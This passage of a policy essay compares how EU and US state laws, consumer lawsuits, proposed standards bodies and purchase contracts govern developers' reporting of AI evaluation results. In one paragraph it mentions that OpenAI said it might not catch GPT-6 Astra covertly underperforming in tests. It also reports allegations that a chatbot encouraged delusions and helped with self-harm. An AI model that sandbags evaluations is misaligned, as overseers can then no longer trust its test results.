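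The Code also sets a standard for elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires methods that are at least state of the art and match what potential misusers could do. A developer that got a low score from one careless prompt would fail this requirement even if it described the prompt honestly.

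Developers must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are usually enough to reveal a gross mistake. If a grader had marked 30% of the answers wrongly, there would be an 83% chance that the samples included at least one of those errors, compared with 23% if it had marked 5% wrongly.

"All results" is the closest any of these laws comes to an inclusion rule, but the developer judges which results are relevant, and the Code doesn't specify whether ten runs of one test count as ten results or one. The developer may also send the report to the AI Office through a secure channel, so a customer comparing two models may never see it.

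The Code gives independent evaluators a larger role than California does. Developers must include any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify not having involved any. After release, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Developers can't train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

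The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate from a request for documents, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

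The Commission can also test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including access to the weights. It may make the developer turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which should help keep the test questions private. The Commission appoints any independent experts itself, after considering their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

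| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers report all runs? | No, only summaries of risk assessments and results | No, same summaries | No, same summaries, machine-readable | All results relevant to systemic risk, filed with the AI Office |
| Must they describe elicitation? | No | No, though the new office might add it | No | Yes |
| Must an outsider verify? | No | No | Yes, an annual compliance audit | Outside evaluators or a justification; the Commission can test |
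| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of turnover |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

There is very little enforcement to judge these laws by. California's law has applied for eleven months and the Commission's powers for four, and neither seems to have led to a published penalty for a deficient model report.

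All four laws are about danger. The imaginary developer that advertised 85% on a coding test, without mentioning that the model had five attempts at each task, would break none of the reporting rules in the table. Customers misled by the score would have to rely on more general laws.

### Consumer law and the case against OpenAI

American state laws against deceiving consumers apply to AI companies of any size, even though they don't mention AI. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied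 that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

The allegations are unproven, but the case is a good test of how far ordinary law applies to safety claims. The states have to establish what a reasonable parent would have understood "safe" to mean, and that OpenAI's product fell short of it. If they win, developers will have to be more careful with broad assurances. If a court decides that "safe" is too vague to be false, developers will have a reason to prefer vague slogans such as "our most aligned model" to tables of results, because the slogans will carry less legal risk.

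Neither outcome would require OpenAI to publish a list of its tests. A deception case starts from something the company said and usually comes after customers have been harmed. Many consumer laws also protect households better than businesses, but the closest readers of coding scores are often corporate buyers.

A presentation standard would make such cases easier to bring, as GIPS did for the SEC. If a developer wrote that its card followed a published AI standard, an attorney general could check the card against the rules instead of arguing about what "safe" means.

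### Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by fees from Wall Street firms, that writes and enforces rules for those firms under the SEC's supervision. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), the proposed body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and would develop ways to assess them, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security. Developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release and work with the body to resolve any problems. Outside auditors would take part, and the tests would focus on cyberattacks, biological threats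 and other high-risk areas.

Model cards are a small part of the plan. The body would popularise best practices for them but would not require developers to follow them. It could still choose a common set-up for each major benchmark, keep the register of tests that developers announce in advance, and update both every few months without waiting for a legislature.

FINRA has power because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join a body of this kind, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A developer expelled from the voluntary version of Hassabis's body could keep selling its models. Congress could change that by requiring developers above a certain size to join, or big customers could do so by refusing to buy from developers that hadn't joined.

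### The bills in Congress

None of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI had become law as of December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

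Schiff's approach has the most leverage over reporting, because a regulator that approves releases can refuse to consider an application that omits runs. That would give developers a strong reason to hand over the records. Evaluators inside the company would be better placed to notice that something was missing. Neither power guarantees that the public would learn anything unless the law also required publication.

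*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a framework that the Trump administration uses to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The administration hasn't disclosed the framework's contents. After the group Protect Democracy sued for the records, the government produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. A developer may well pass such an evaluation for good reasons, but a customer can't tell what the evaluation required.

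### What buyers can demand

A large customer can make the reporting rules binding without a new law by putting them in the purchase contract. It can require the developer to guarantee that the card follows the rules, reserve the right to inspect the logs, and set the consequences if the guarantee is false. If a buyer could withhold 10% of a $50 million contract, the developer could lose $5 million, more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

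Pension funds made GIPS close to compulsory for traditional managers by insisting on it, but hedge fund investors mostly didn't. AI buyers may resemble the hedge fund investors. A company that wants the best coding model won't switch to the third-best just because the leader's card omits some runs, and a small business that clicks to accept standard terms can't negotiate.

Governments have more bargaining power and already have to justify their purchases. A supplier that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. A false statement about a benchmark could therefore cost a developer far more in a federal bid than on a launch page. But federal contracts can also limit disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract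 between a developer and a federal body, so an agency that insisted on secrecy might override the state's reporting rules.

### Objections to compulsion

Rules about AI become outdated quickly. It helps that the state laws name no benchmarks, but they fix a computing threshold, and a more efficient developer could stay below it while building an equally dangerous model. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes, though only the legislature can adopt them. New York's rule-making office should be able to move faster. The duties the laws impose can last much longer than the definitions. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want AI companies to adopt principles that corporate reporting already uses, such as comparability between companies and consistent methods from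 year to year. A requirement to report the average of all valid runs is a rule of this kind.

Compliance costs are a weaker objection to these laws than to regulation in general. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Newer chips would lower the figure, but a company that can pay close to that much can afford to write a report. The state laws' additional requirements apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, New York exempts university research, and the EU Code lets smaller firms give less detail. A standard that also covered ordinary capability claims would reach many more developers. It should require small developers only to disclose what they did, including if they ran a test only once. It is sensible to exempt small firms from writing a long report, but much harder to defend excusing them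 from penalties for false statements.

Liability could make developers less candid. OpenAI volunteered that it would probably fail to catch GPT-6 Astra if the model covertly underperformed in tests, and a cautious lawyer might have cut that sentence. Developers can also move their promises into voluntary documents. Anthropic now has a compliance framework under SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. This arrangement is open and legal, but because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own compliance framework, every company has an incentive to promise less in that framework.

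The good-faith defence in the state laws partly answers this objection, because an honest forecast that turns out wrong shouldn't lead to a penalty. A standard could also protect developers that promptly correct their own errors. It should specify the minimum contents of a report, so that a developer can't reduce its liability by leaving out the number of runs. It should also treat a claim of completeness as reasonable only if the developer kept records that could support it, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by not checking whether the claim was true.

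Large firms may end up writing the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Lawmakers also postponed the effective date by a year and ruled out suits by private citizens. Some of these changes are reasonable, and developers know things that legislators don't. But Hassabis would be subject to the body he proposes, and Illinois lets developers choose their auditors. Independent experts also take jobs with developers and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. Publishing drafts and comments would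 help, as would giving customers and outside researchers a majority on any standards board and having the regulator appoint the examiners, as the Commission does.

The US Constitution limits what a government can make a company say. Courts generally allow it to require plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, if the burden isn't excessive. They are much more suspicious of rules that make a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The number of runs, the average score and the tools used are plain facts, so a standard for presenting them should be fairly safe from legal challenge. A rule that made developers explain why their model's risks are acceptable, as the EU Code does, would be easier to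 challenge in an American court.

The laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers, but they don't exempt them. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and the EU's duties apply to models on its market. A company with customers or assets in those places has something to lose. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, which few commercial developers would want to abandon. A developer in China that posts its weights for free download and sells nothing in America could probably ignore a fine from any of those states.

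Claims about open-weight models are also the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can repeat the published tests on the exact version the developer released. If the law can't reach the developer, a standard could put the duty on the cloud company that sells access to the model. That company could publish its own test results for the version it serves, and would have to label the developer's scores as unverified.
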